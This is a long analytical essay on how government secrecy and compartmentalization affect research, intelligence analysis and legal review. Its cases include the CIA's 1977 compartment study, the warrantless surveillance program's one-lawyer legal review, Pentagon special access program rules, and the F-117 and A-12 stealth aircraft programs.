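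The public evidence is not enough to confidently attribute any of the $69 million or the year's delay to secrecy. Most of the cost and delay came from closing a plant and then opening the new one late. It is still reasonable to argue that secrecy made things worse. If Fogbank had been an ordinary industrial material, other companies might have made it, and the agency could have hired their engineers or read their papers. Officials classified even its composition and use, so when the few people who knew the process retired, nobody outside could replace them. GAO also based its public account on a classified report, which may contain more.

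### Isolation in Soviet science

American critics of secrecy sometimes cited the Soviet Union as a warning. Soviet research was more closed than American research, and Quist repeats a claim that poor exchange of ideas between fields helped hold it back. The claim is consistent with what he and the Seitz task force say about secrecy in general.

His evidence is thin. He repeats the claim second-hand, without naming a duplicated project or an error that outsiders would have caught. Soviet scientists also faced central planning, political interference and a shortage of good computers, any of which could have slowed them. And some of their most secret work went very well. Besides the gas centrifuge, they built a hydrogen bomb within a few years of the Americans. In 1955 the Soviet government opened a second weapons laboratory, in the Urals, to compete with its first.

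## Two official inquiries into compartmented intelligence, 1977 and 2009

Intelligence analysts, like scientists, draw conclusions from incomplete evidence and rely on colleagues to catch mistakes. Two official inquiries examined how compartments affect this work. In March 1977 the CIA studied the codeword compartments that its own analysts used. In July 2009 five inspectors general, who investigate their own federal agencies, reported on a secret surveillance program whose legal review had depended on one lawyer. The investigators could question people with and without access to the compartments, which outsiders can rarely do, though neither inquiry concerned a laboratory.

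### The CIA's survey and interviews

In 1977 the CIA had three main codeword systems. One covered intercepted communications and another covered information from spy planes and satellites. Censors removed the name of the third from the public text. The three systems together took up perhaps half of the agency's working hours. In 1975 one CIA office distributed 444,870 compartmented intelligence reports and 98,551 others.

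The researchers collected 163 completed questionnaires. The sample was not random, but they considered it representative of the CIA's directorates, jobs, grades and lengths of service. Of the respondents, 131 had access to at least one compartment, and 73% said that nobody had denied them codeword information and that they regularly received what they needed. On this evidence, compartments were not a serious problem for the agency.

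In interviews, people who worked closely with the compartments gave a worse impression than the survey had. They described confusing rules, information that other agencies held back, and evidence on one subject scattered among several compartments. The CIA did not think this contradicted the survey, and both could be accurate if most employees were content while some analysts in important fields were stuck.

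Each method also had a bias. Analysts can report a refusal only if they have asked for something, and they have to know that information exists before they can ask for it. The study mentions analysts who could have used satellite or aircraft photographs but did not request them because they did not know they were available. These analysts could truthfully have answered that nobody had denied them anything, so the 73% figure probably makes access look better than it was. The interviews probably made it look worse, because they concentrated on people who dealt with the compartments' problems. The CIA published no count of how often each problem occurred.

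### How the compartments got in the way

Any agency could create a compartment and decide who could have access. Committees tried to coordinate the rules, but the agency that owned the information made the final decision. Nobody could easily count the compartments, because it was hard to find anyone who knew about them all. The CIA had no central record of which ones each employee could enter. Analysts sometimes had to delay a report to check its markings with specialists, and even the specialists struggled with information that belonged to two compartments.

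The people who collected the information had designed most of these rules to protect their equipment and methods. They tended to divide everyone into collectors and readers, but an analyst needs to know more than a reader does. Suppose an analyst hears from a spy about a new Soviet missile and asks for a satellite photograph to check. If the angle of the sun makes the picture inconclusive, the analyst needs to know that the satellite can take another at a different time of day, but not how it does so. Under a strict division, the analyst may not learn that a second picture is possible.

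The CIA also had too few billets, or places for cleared staff, in two Navy compartments. By one estimate, the staff who studied electronic signals needed ten times as many in one of them. Managers briefed analysts in and out so that they could take turns. If ten analysts share one billet, all ten eventually learn the secret, but only one can work on it at a time. The quota therefore removed most of the benefit of sharing the information, but did not reduce the number of people who learned it.

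Sanitization let some information out, but by one estimate it removed between a quarter and a third of the original content. Guidance was poor; the manual for sanitizing information from spy planes and satellites dated from 1956, four years before officials created the satellite compartment. Two experienced analysts said that under deadline pressure they quickly cut anything that looked sensitive. Much of what sanitization removes concerns how the information was obtained, so readers lose details that would help them judge its reliability, as scientists would if a paper had no methods section.

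Compartments also made analysts less willing to speak. Those who knew they were missing compartmented information on a subject were often more hesitant to give their views, especially if a colleague told them, "You don't have all the clearances." They might therefore keep quiet about a sound objection based entirely on information that everyone could see. Some people with access came to think that codeword information was more accurate than other evidence. Others collected clearances for status, and some analysts took exclusion as a challenge and used personal contacts to get around it. The codewords did make people careful, and even among employees who took other secrets home, few would take codeword material. But the CIA thought that, on balance, these psychological effects weakened security.

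The researchers had few before-and-after comparisons, but one official review provided something similar. It examined how well agencies had answered an important intelligence question in the 1975 fiscal year. Where agencies had shared data widely enough to coordinate their collection, they completed all or nearly all of the tasks. Compartments had hampered other parts of the effort. The question's subject is still secret, so it is impossible to tell whether the tasks with shared data were also easier.

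### Pearl Harbor

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. In June 1941, Army and Navy intelligence agreed that only nine people would receive them, essentially the top civilian and military officials concerned with national security. The commanders in Hawaii did not get the messages regularly, and nobody pieced them together or compared them with information from other sources. The CIA blamed the disaster in large part on this mishandling of compartmented intelligence.

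A message from September 1941 gives this explanation some support. The Japanese government asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which part of the harbor. Officials in Washington read the request but did not pass it on to the commanders in Hawaii, who had the most reason to worry about it.

But the officials in Washington had access to the message and still did not recognize it as a warning. None of the decrypted messages named Pearl Harbor as a target. Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack, which the CIA used for its figures on the codebreaking staff, put more emphasis on the mass of irrelevant and conflicting information that hid the important signs. Sending the messages to more people would not have removed that information, although more readers might have helped to sort through it.

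The list was small because Japan would have changed its cipher if it had learned that the Americans could read it. Japan kept using the cipher until the end of the war, by which time thousands of Americans were receiving intelligence from intercepted messages. The limit of nine was therefore probably tighter than secrecy required, though the Americans may have been lucky.

The CIA went further and suggested that arguably every intelligence failure since Pearl Harbor was due in some degree to abuses of compartmentation. One of its examples was the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea captured in 1968. Most analysts did not know the ship was off the North Korean coast, so they had no reason to warn anyone about unusual naval activity there. The example is persuasive, but the general claim is too easy to make, because after almost any failure investigators can find someone who lacked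 useful information, and they seldom count the times the same restrictions did no harm.

### The proposed reforms

The study proposed that agencies get approval from the Director of Central Intelligence, who then oversaw all the intelligence agencies, before creating a compartment that would keep information from other agencies. It also recommended a central record of everyone's access and an annual review to release information that was no longer sensitive. At the time, information usually left a compartment only if someone noticed that it was harmless and would be useful to people outside.

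The most ambitious proposal was to replace all the compartments with one. Anyone given access would need to have passed a full background investigation, and written criteria would set out what collectors, analysts and policymakers each needed to know. The researchers acknowledged that such plans could be confusing in practice. One earlier scheme had only replaced old codewords with new ones, and a single compartment would still need a way to get the right information to the right people.

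They were encouraged that fairly broad access within the CIA had apparently caused no significant security problems. That judgment soon looked too optimistic. In early 1978 William Kampiles, who had recently left a junior job at the CIA, sold the Soviet Union a manual for the newest American photographic satellite for $3,000. The collectors had good reason for their fears, although many of their rules were unreasonable.

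The study is better evidence of how compartments hinder scientific work than of how much they hinder it. It left out the compartments most like research projects, which protected the engineering of new collection systems. It found that many Defense Department technicians were trying to counter Soviet weapons without the compartmented intelligence about those weapons. A technician could do excellent engineering and still design for the wrong threat. But the CIA did not identify a design that failed for this reason or estimate how much time the technicians lost.

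### One lawyer and a surveillance program

The Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) concerns a smaller group and a more specific failure. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect international calls and messages without a court order if one party had suspected links to al-Qa'ida or an associated group. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required the government to get an order from a special court for this kind of surveillance inside the United States. The president renewed the program about every 45 days, and the attorney general usually certified the renewals as legal.

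The inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies interviewed about 200 people and published a summary in July 2009. They also wrote a longer version (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009), which was classified in its entirety (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2015). A partly censored copy became public in 2015.

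John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the first legal opinions supporting the program. The office advises the government on whether its actions are legal. Several of its lawyers normally review each opinion, but the White House gave only Yoo access to the program from the office. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, did not know he was working on it. Until Yoo left in May 2003, the only other Justice Department officials outside the FBI with access were Attorney General John Ashcroft and James Baker, who ran the office that took surveillance applications to the special court.

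| Person or group | Role | When they gained access |
|---|---|---|
| Ashcroft | Certified the program as legal | 4 October 2001, the day he first certified it |
| Yoo | Wrote the first legal opinions | At the start, in October 2001 |
| NSA inspector general | Checked the NSA's conduct | August 2002 |
| Patrick Philbin | Took over Yoo's role | 2003, after Yoo left |
| Jack Goldsmith | Succeeded Bybee | 17 November 2003 |
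| James Comey | Deputy attorney general from December 2003 | Early 2004 |
| Terrorism prosecutors | Had to judge what evidence to give defendants | Mid-2004 |
| Bybee and Larry Thompson | Yoo's supervisor and Comey's predecessor | Never |

Yoo's first opinion on the actual program was dated 2 November 2001, almost a month after the program began. He acknowledged in the opinion that it had not gone through the usual editing and review because the subject was so sensitive and time was short. Urgency may explain why nobody reviewed that opinion, but it does not explain why he was still the office's only lawyer on the program in October 2002, a year after it began, or why his opinion that month repeated the same basic analysis.

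### What the next readers found

Philbin and Goldsmith found serious faults in Yoo's work. Yoo had argued that the 1978 law did not clearly restrict the president's power to order surveillance for national security. But his opinions never mentioned a section of that law allowing surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests Congress had considered wartime surveillance and deliberately limited it, which counts against his argument. Yoo also did not discuss *Youngstown*, a leading 1952 Supreme Court case on the division of power between the president and Congress.

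The law and the case were both public, so noticing that they had been omitted took no secret knowledge. A colleague with no technical background might have found both omissions in an afternoon, but could not read the opinion without access to the program. Yoo had also described some of the program's activities inaccurately, which a reviewer could notice only by knowing what the NSA was doing. In May 2004 Ashcroft wrote that he had been certifying the program under a misimpression of those activities until Philbin and Goldsmith explained this to him.

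The errors did not last long once someone else could read the opinions. Philbin told Ashcroft about the problems in August 2003, about three months after Yoo left, when the first opinion had stood for 21 months. Philbin then thought the analysis was faulty but its conclusions were probably right. He and Goldsmith later decided that parts of the program had no adequate legal support.

The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that relying on a single lawyer was "extraordinary and inappropriate" and that the lack of review had contributed to an analysis that was at least factually flawed. Yoo and Ashcroft did not give interviews, so the inspectors did not hear Yoo's defense of his work. They also could not establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more help, though the White House had refused his requests to give his chief of staff and Thompson access.

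### March 2004

On 6 March 2004 Goldsmith and Philbin told White House officials that some of the program's activities should stop. The authorization was due to expire on 11 March, and Ashcroft was in the hospital with severe pancreatitis. Comey, who was standing in for him, refused to support certain activities unless the White House changed them. According to Comey, Vice President Dick Cheney warned him that his refusal would put thousands of lives at risk.

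On the evening of 10 March, White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales and Chief of Staff Andrew Card went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to sign the renewal. Comey testified that Ashcroft described his legal concerns and then said that Comey was the attorney general. The next day President Bush renewed the program with Gonzales's certification in place of the Justice Department's. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters.

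Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March. The president's response made Comey think that nobody had fully informed Bush of the Justice Department's objections. On 17 March Bush changed some activities and stopped others that the department considered legally unsupported. In May, Goldsmith and Philbin completed a 108-page opinion that defended the surveillance of al-Qa'ida's communications on a different ground, Congress's authorization of military force after the attacks. Wider access had exposed weaknesses in the program and produced a better argument for the part that continued.

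The government might have had this dispute in 2001 if more lawyers had seen the program then. The dispute would still have been hard, because the two sides disagreed about presidential power as well as Yoo's omissions. But officials could have settled it before the program had run for more than two years, and without a deadline a few days away.

### Why officials kept the group small

Gonzales told the inspectors that the president had decided to keep the program a "close hold" and personally decided every request to give access to people who did not help run it. In 2006 he had told a Senate committee that the president made these decisions because the program was so important. Officials also feared more attacks, and a terrorist who knew about the surveillance could have avoided it. According to Gonzales, Ashcroft complained that the limits on access were inconvenient but never gave him the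 impression that they made the legal advice worse.

In the longer version of their report, the Offices of Inspectors General give Michael Hayden's more specific reason for the ten-month delay in admitting the NSA's inspector general. Hayden, the agency's director, thought it inappropriate to bring him in while the program's duration was unknown and its operations were still unsettled. By August 2002 Hayden wanted him involved and had to persuade the White House to agree. The inspector general's office later reviewed the program's controls ten times. In 2005 it compared the approved list of phone numbers and other targets with those actually under surveillance. Some targets remained under surveillance after they should have been removed, some approved targets had never been added, and others were wrong because of typing mistakes.

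Concern about leaks is a weak reason for excluding the lawyers. At the start, Hayden explained the program to 80 or 90 people in an NSA conference room. Two more lawyers would have increased that group by less than 3%, and presumably raised the risk of a leak by about as little. Yet they could have multiplied the number of people reviewing Yoo's opinions. The NSA's own lawyers supported the program, but they worked for the agency running it.

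The restrictions also created odd procedures that attracted attention. Judges on the special court needed to know whether applications contained information from the program, but for years only the chief judge had access. Baker had to ask lawyers in his office to compile lists and sometimes change their applications without telling them why. He told them they did not have to sign anything they were uncomfortable with, and he had to reassign some cases. The process was slow and complicated, but the inspectors found no case where it prevented the government from getting a surveillance order. Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in that office who had never been admitted to the program, noticed the special handling. He later said publicly that he had alerted *The New York Times*, which revealed part of the program in December 2005.

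### How analysts used the program

The restrictions also affected the people who were supposed to use the intelligence. CIA officials told the Offices of Inspectors General that too few working analysts had access and that senior managers had at first received a disproportionate share of the places. Those given access received no formal training beyond the initial briefing, and many said the lack of guidance surprised and frustrated them. FBI agents complained that the tips they received lacked detail. Most of the tips turned out to have no connection to terrorism, though many FBI witnesses still thought them worth checking.

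Compartments were only one reason analysts made little use of the program. Many of its reports were vague, and the analysts with access were busy and had other sources that were quicker and easier to use. More access would not have solved these problems. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the program had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Hayden considered it extremely valuable and cited cases where he said it had helped disrupt terrorists.

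Secrecy made this disagreement hard to settle. To protect the program, the NSA often distributed information from it without naming the source. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from different agencies, often could not tell whether a report had come from the program, so they could not judge the program by the quality of its reports. The CIA also had no system for tracking how its analysts used the information, and its inspector general could not reach an independent conclusion about the program's overall effectiveness. Researchers would face the same difficulty if they received results without being told which instrument had produced them.

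The surveillance program offers stronger evidence about how compartmentalization affects review than about how it affects discovery. Investigators could date the errors, name the people whom the White House had excluded, and show that new readers found the problems soon after gaining access. But this is a single case, and legal opinions can't be tested by experiment. A laboratory may discover a wrong calculation when a device fails, so an unreviewed legal error could last longer than most scientific ones. The comparison is closest for research that is also hard to test, such as warhead design since explosive testing ended. The case also shows a danger in any compartment where the people who want a project to go ahead control the access list, because they can choose who reviews it.

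## Pentagon special access programs

The people who run or oversee a special access program largely decide who may see its work. In the surveillance program described above, the White House used that power to keep out lawyers who would have found mistakes. A weapons program can also exclude useful engineers, cost analysts, and the commanders who will use the weapon. The programs' managers argue that small, closed teams work quickly, and that an enemy who learns of a weapon early can prepare for it.

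The Air Force's F-117 and the Navy's A-12, two stealth aircraft of the 1980s, often come up in this argument. Both were special access programs, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the F-117 worked and the A-12 never flew.

### Who may create a program

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama issued in December 2009, set the basic rules for special access programs. Only the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the attorney general, the Director of National Intelligence, and their principal deputies can create one, unless the president authorizes someone else. If no statute requires the program, the official must find that the threat to specific information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level would not protect it. Officials must keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum" and review each one every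 year.

The Department of Defense's procedure, *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), sorts programs into tiers. Broad "umbrellas" at the top group similar secrets, and compartments and sub-compartments sit below them. Each of these counts as a special access program, and a person admitted to one normally gets access to everything beneath it.

An office that wants to protect a new secret first asks the department's central office for special access programs to open a temporary project. Within 45 days, the requesting office must submit a plan that describes the secret in plain language, explains why ordinary controls are not enough, and gives criteria for ending the protection. The plan must also recommend whether to share the secret with foreign governments. A working group from across the department then considers whether the secret fits into an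 existing program. If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days, the project ends unless it has a waiver.

The deputy secretary of defense must approve any program for a "new and novel" secret. For other secrets, the director of the central office can approve new compartments if the working group agrees. The director's authority is hard to reconcile with the executive order, which lets only the secretary and the deputy create programs, because the department counts every compartment as a program. Officials may see these compartments as divisions of something the deputy has already approved.

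### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived

Special access programs also differ in how much officials can admit about them.

| Type | What officials can say | Who in Congress can have access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | The program exists, but details such as its technologies and materials are classified | Members of the committees that oversee it, and a few committee staff |
| Unacknowledged | Nothing to anyone without authorization, including that it exists | The same people |
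| Waived | The same as unacknowledged, with tighter limits on access and on reports to Congress | Each committee's chair, senior minority member, staff directors and one security manager |

The secretary or deputy secretary of defense can add people to the list for a waived program. The personal staff of members of Congress cannot have access to any special access program. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can gain access for specific projects.

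The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the Pentagon to send Congress a report on these programs by 1 March each year, with every program's description, milestones, past costs and expected costs. A second report, due by 1 February, must justify each new program and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission, which could help Congress spot two closed teams doing the same work. The secretary can leave information out if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee.

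It is unclear whether the two annual reports are still required. An editorial note in the U.S. Code lists them among reporting requirements that ended on 31 December 2021. But the code's *Special access programs* section still contained the text of the requirements in August 2026, and the Pentagon's 2024 instruction still directs officials to contribute to reports to Congress.

The law still clearly bars the Pentagon from starting a special access program until it has notified the defense committees and 30 days have passed. The 2024 instruction states this wait only for new umbrella programs, although the law doesn't limit it to them. According to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Title 10, §119a*, the defense secretary also cannot cut off the committees' existing access to classified programs.

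### How a cleared engineer gets in

As with any compartment, someone inside a special access program nominates the engineer, and an approving official decides. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires the engineer to pass the usual checks and have something to contribute to the program or its oversight. The test for need-to-know changed in 2024 and now takes account of the engineer's role in separate, related programs.

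The importance of that role depends on the kind of program. The instruction distinguishes "Joint Force Integration" programs, which the department intends to share fairly widely among its forces, from more restricted "Strategic Enabler" programs. An engineer might develop radar-absorbing coatings for a secret aircraft while the team on a secret missile struggles with the same kind of coating.

- If the missile is a Joint Force Integration program, the approving official must consider whether admitting her would help the two teams collaborate and innovate. The military service can delegate this decision to a fairly junior official.
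- If it is a Strategic Enabler program, the official must ignore that possibility. She can get in only if the missile program needs her for its own work, and the decision stays with the program manager or the service's special access office.

An engineer at a private company also needs a contract that covers the information, so expertise alone does not get a company's staff admitted to a program.

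The new test partly addresses the Seitz task force's complaint that short access lists leave out useful people, but it cannot help an engineer whom nobody inside thinks to nominate. The Pentagon has not published how often officials admit people for their ability to connect two programs.

### The programs nobody could count

These rules are much more orderly than those of the 1980s, when spending on special access programs grew quickly. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988) reported that the Pentagon could not say how many such programs it had. It had no clear definition of one, no central office that knew about them all, and no complete list. Officials said keeping a list would be a security risk.

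GAO also found that officials often justified a program by saying its subject was sensitive, without showing that normal security would fail. Almost any weapon is sensitive, so this reasoning could justify special access for most military research. The lack of a list of programs also hurt research, because nobody could reliably check whether two programs were solving the same problem, or tell a team that another had already solved it.

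Congress had already begun to respond, passing the law requiring annual reports in December 1987. In 1990 it added the 30-day wait, which took effect in October 1991. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989), which came a year after the agency's first review, reported that more organizations were monitoring the programs and that senior managers had a stronger role. But some of the new monitors had trouble getting access in time, and the Air Force and Navy were not fully complying with the Pentagon's own reporting rules.

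GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) reported that oversight had become stronger and more centralized, and that the Pentagon was giving Congress adequate information. The department also began counting its programs, and in 1997 a commission on government secrecy chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan put the number at about 150. The Department of Defense now requires its offices to record everyone's access in a single database, which the central office maintains.

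In 1989, GAO noted that the Air Force and Navy were exempting more contracts from security inspection by the Defense Investigative Service, an agency outside the programs. The 2024 instruction goes further. That agency's successor will stop overseeing security at special access contractors by July 2029, and each military service or defense agency will choose another office to do it. The new inspectors may know the programs better, but they will be less independent of them.

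### The F-117

Lockheed won the competition that led to the F-117, but it was almost left out. In the mid-1970s the Pentagon's advanced research agency asked several companies to study aircraft that radar could not easily detect, but it did not ask Lockheed, which had not built a fighter for years. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret design group, wrote in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994) that the agency did not know about the company's work for the CIA on spy planes that reflected little radar. Rich heard about the study, got the CIA's permission to describe that work, and persuaded the Pentagon agency to let Lockheed compete.

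In this case secrecy hid the most useful company from the officials who needed it. The mistake did little damage because Rich found out in time, but he did so through his contacts rather than any procedure for matching experts with problems.

Lockheed also benefited from Soviet openness. Its engineer Denys Overholser needed a way to calculate how an aircraft's edges scatter radar waves. He found an important part of the answer in a paper that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in Moscow in 1962 and that the US Air Force had translated. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because publication let a useful idea reach an engineer Ufimtsev had never heard of, who then used it to build a weapon against the Soviet Union.

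Lockheed flew a small demonstrator, Have Blue, in December 1977. The Air Force approved full development of the F-117 in November 1978, the first one flew in June 1981, and the first unit was ready for combat in October 1983. The Pentagon did not admit that the aircraft existed until November 1988, ten years after approving it.

Five years from approval to a combat-ready unit is fast, and supporters of special access often credit secrecy for the speed. Two fighters the United States developed openly in the same period provide a rough comparison.

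| Aircraft | Special access? | Start of full development | Months to first flight | Months to first combat-ready unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | No | January 1975 | 23 | 69 |
| F/A-18 | No | January 1976 | 34 | 84 |
| F-117 | Yes | November 1978 | 31 | 59 |

The F-117 took longer to reach its first flight than the F-16 and slightly less time than the F/A-18. It was the quickest to enter service, by ten months. But its first unit was small, and the Air Force bought only 59 production aircraft, whereas the other two programs had to equip many squadrons. All three had flown a demonstrator or prototype before full development began. Lockheed also saved time by adapting parts from other aircraft, including the F/A-18's engines and the F-16's flight controls. So the F-117 shows that a secret program can be fast, but not that secrecy made it faster than an open program with a similar plan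 would have been.

Lockheed lost both Have Blue demonstrators in testing, one in May 1978 after a hard landing damaged its landing gear and the other in July 1979 after a fire. In April 1982 the first production F-117 crashed on takeoff because someone had connected part of its flight controls wrongly, and the pilot was badly hurt. More inspectors might have caught that mistake, but open programs also lose aircraft to faulty assembly, and there is no public finding that the access rules were to blame.

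Secrecy is easier to connect with two later deaths. To keep people from seeing the F-117, the Air Force based it at a remote airfield in Nevada and let its operational pilots fly it only at night. The pilots went home at weekends and lived by day, then switched back on Monday, and fatigue became a serious worry. Pilots died in crashes in July 1986 and October 1987, and both had probably become disoriented in the dark. They would have needed night training anyway, because the F-117 was designed to attack at night, but secrecy meant they could not learn to fly it in daylight first.

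The secrecy also made the F-117 harder to use. Commanders who didn't know about it could not include it in their plans, and regular units could not practice with it. The Pentagon revealed the aircraft in 1988 partly, it said, so that it could fly it by day and combine it with other forces. To help prevent this problem, the 2024 instruction requires an office to tell the relevant military planners about a secret weapon once it expects the weapon to be usable within 36 months.

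The benefits of the decade of secrecy are harder to determine. The aircraft's shape was better hidden than its existence. The government had announced in 1980 that it was working on stealth, and magazines speculated about the aircraft for years. But a popular toy model of the supposed stealth fighter, sold in 1986, had smooth curves, while the real aircraft was made of flat panels. A foreign radar engineer who saw an accurate picture could have begun estimating which radars would detect it. Secrecy therefore probably delayed Soviet countermeasures, though no public evidence shows by how long.

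The F-117 flew almost 1,300 missions in the 1991 Gulf War without a loss, more than two years after the Pentagon had released its picture. An acknowledged program could also have kept secret the details that still protected the aircraft, such as exactly how it appeared on different radars. The F-117's war record therefore does not settle whether the program's existence had to be secret too.

### The A-12

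The A-12 was to be a stealth bomber that could fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a contract to develop it and build the first eight. The companies would have to pay any costs above a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. They were to deliver the first aircraft in June 1990.

Instead, the companies told the Navy that month that costs would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb, and that the first flight would be much later than planned. The aircraft was also several thousand pounds too heavy, a serious fault in a carrier aircraft. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had told Congress in April that the program was in good shape.

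The Navy asked one of its senior lawyers, Chester Paul Beach, to find out why Cheney had not known. His November 1990 report showed that people with full access to the program had the warning signs.

| Who | Had access? | What they knew in the spring of 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' managers | Yes | Costs and weight were too high and the schedule was slipping |
| The Navy's program manager | Yes | Monthly cost reports pointed to an overrun, but he relied on more hopeful forecasts |
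| A cost analyst on the defense secretary's staff | Yes | The contract was likely to go well over its ceiling |
| Cheney | Yes | Officials had told him that the program was sound |
| The defense committees | Some members and staff | What Cheney told them in April |

The cost analyst's role is the most revealing because she provided the kind of outside check that critics of special access want. She worked for neither the Navy nor the companies, and she reached roughly the right answer from the program's own figures. The check failed because her warning did not get past her superiors to Cheney. If the program had admitted five more analysts, they might all have agreed with her, and Cheney still might not have heard from any of them.

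Beach blamed an "abiding cultural problem" in which officials were reluctant to pass bad news upward, and he thought it extended beyond the Navy. Managers had a particular reason for reluctance that spring, because Cheney was reviewing the Pentagon's most expensive aircraft to decide which to cut, and reporting a large overrun would have put their own programs at risk.

The fixed-price contract made this worse. A fixed price is reasonable for something a company has built before, but nobody had built a stealth aircraft for carriers, so the companies were promising a price for work they could not yet describe in detail. Once they were losing money, they had a reason to delay admitting it in the hope that the Navy would renegotiate. A rival team led by Northrop, which was already building the B-2 stealth bomber, had declined to make a final offer on those terms.

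The Air Force's C-17 transport, which was not a special access program, had much the same trouble as the A-12. McDonnell Douglas was also developing the C-17, under a contract with a price ceiling. The program ran more than $1 billion over and fell behind schedule, and the aircraft was heavier than planned. In 1993 the defense secretary disciplined Air Force officials for how they had handled the company's problems. Newspapers covered the C-17, yet its managers still put off reporting bad news. A fixed price and optimistic managers were therefore enough to cause most of the A-12's problems.

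Access limits probably helped conceal the A-12's problems for longer, though the effect is hard to measure. Reporters, most congressional staff and independent experts could not examine the figures, so they had few other ways to learn of a warning that an official withheld. The companies gave their formal warning about five weeks after Cheney's testimony, so in that case more openness might have revealed the problems only a few months earlier. It could have revealed them earlier still if outsiders had questioned the price and weight in 1988.

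Compartmentalization may also have hurt the A-12's engineering. Cheney refused to rescue the program, and the Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991, saying the companies had failed to perform. The companies sued, arguing in part that the government already knew from the F-117 and the B-2 how difficult stealth aircraft were to design and manufacture, and had not shared that knowledge. If this was true, engineers on the A-12 were repeating mistakes that engineers in other compartments had already made and corrected.

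No court ever decided whether the companies' claim was true. Examining it would have revealed what the government knew about stealth, so the judges stopped that part of the case to protect military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that neither side could win anything from the other on this defense, because it was plausible but impossible to try. The dispute ended in 2014, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, gave the Navy aircraft and other benefits worth about $400 million.

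The claim deserves some skepticism because it came from companies trying to avoid a large bill. They had agreed to the price, and the Northrop team's refusal to do so shows that a bidder could see the danger. But Northrop could see it partly because its engineers had worked on the B-2 program. The A-12's cost and weight problems were mostly the fault of the contract and of overly optimistic managers. The compartments around earlier stealth aircraft added to these problems by an unknown, possibly substantial, amount.

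### The managers' defense

People who run special access programs have a reasonable case for strict secrecy. Spies did pursue stealth technology. In 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop, tried to sell documents about it to FBI agents posing as Soviet officers. A weapon that relies on surprise can also lose much of its value once an opponent understands it, whereas a late or expensive weapon may still work.

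Managers also say that a closed program avoids much of the usual paperwork and political interference. Rich's group worked with a small Air Force office that could decide quickly, and few outsiders could demand changes to the design. Joseph and Poznansky make a similar point about secret innovation. But Rich did not attribute his group's success to secrecy. He complained in his memoir that security rules made the F-117 slower and more expensive to build, and that officials classified far too much. Small teams and quick decisions like his group's do not require hiding the work from other cleared engineers.

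The best general evidence comes from GAO's 1992 review, which compared secret and ordinary weapons programs. GAO found that the Pentagon had monitored the secret programs less well, particularly in contracting, technical matters, internal communication and record-keeping, but that both groups had similar cost increases, delays and performance problems.

This result is hard for either side to explain. The secret programs should have done better if freedom from interference made programs much more efficient, and worse if poor oversight and missing experts were as harmful as critics claim. The two effects may have canceled each other out. The groups may also not have been comparable, because the Pentagon tends to give special access to its most ambitious technology, which is more likely to run into trouble, and may assign better people to it. The public summary gives no figures that would help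 separate these explanations.

Even if programs cost about the same with or without special access, the restrictions would still add costs elsewhere. A program can finish on budget while another spends money rediscovering its results, and GAO's comparison of individual programs would not have included that expense.

### Secret space programs

The strongest recent criticism has come from people in charge of military space. In January 2021 General John Hyten, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, called the Pentagon's overclassification "unbelievably ridiculous". Hyten had spent much of his career in space programs, so he understood why they were secret.

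The officials mostly complained that secrecy made it hard to combine systems. A satellite that detects a threat and a satellite that can respond to it are more useful together, but if each belongs to a separate special access program, few people may know about both. Those few have to do all the planning, and they can't explain the plan to the staff who would carry it out. The Manhattan Project had similar trouble combining the Navy's enrichment method with the Army's.

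Allies have even less access to these programs. Before a foreign government can receive special access information, it normally needs a general security agreement with the United States and a separate agreement to protect the information to the Pentagon's special access standards. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense must then approve the disclosure, including the number of foreign positions with access, unless they have delegated the decision. Each foreign officer also needs an equivalent clearance. A country may therefore operate satellites alongside the United States without knowing what the American satellites can do.

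In January 2024 the Pentagon announced that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had approved a new classification policy for space. John Plumb, the assistant secretary for space policy, told reporters that making a space program special access now required a technical reason. A military service's policy decision would no longer be enough, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD ‘completely rewrites’ classification policy for secret space programs* (2024).

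Plumb said the policy replaced a document whose origins went back 20 years. ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DoD’s Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs* quotes him as saying that moving anything from special access to Top Secret would bring "massive value to the warfighter". He also hoped it would eventually let the United States share more with its allies.

If a special access program were moved down to Top Secret, need-to-know would still apply, but someone who had the information could share it with a cleared colleague who needed it, without a nomination, an approving official or a billet. Engineers working on two different satellites could compare designs much more easily. Sharing with allies would still require permission, but not the additional special access agreements.

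Neither the new policy's text nor a list of the programs it has affected is public. More general changes followed in September 2024, when the Pentagon introduced the umbrellas and the broader test for need-to-know. The Department of Defense reissued its security manual in January 2025, and in July 2025 the Department of the Air Force's *Security Enterprise Governance* (2025), which also applies to the Space Force, added the 2024 policy to the service's own rules. These documents show that the reform survived a change of administration, at least on paper, but not whether more people now have access.

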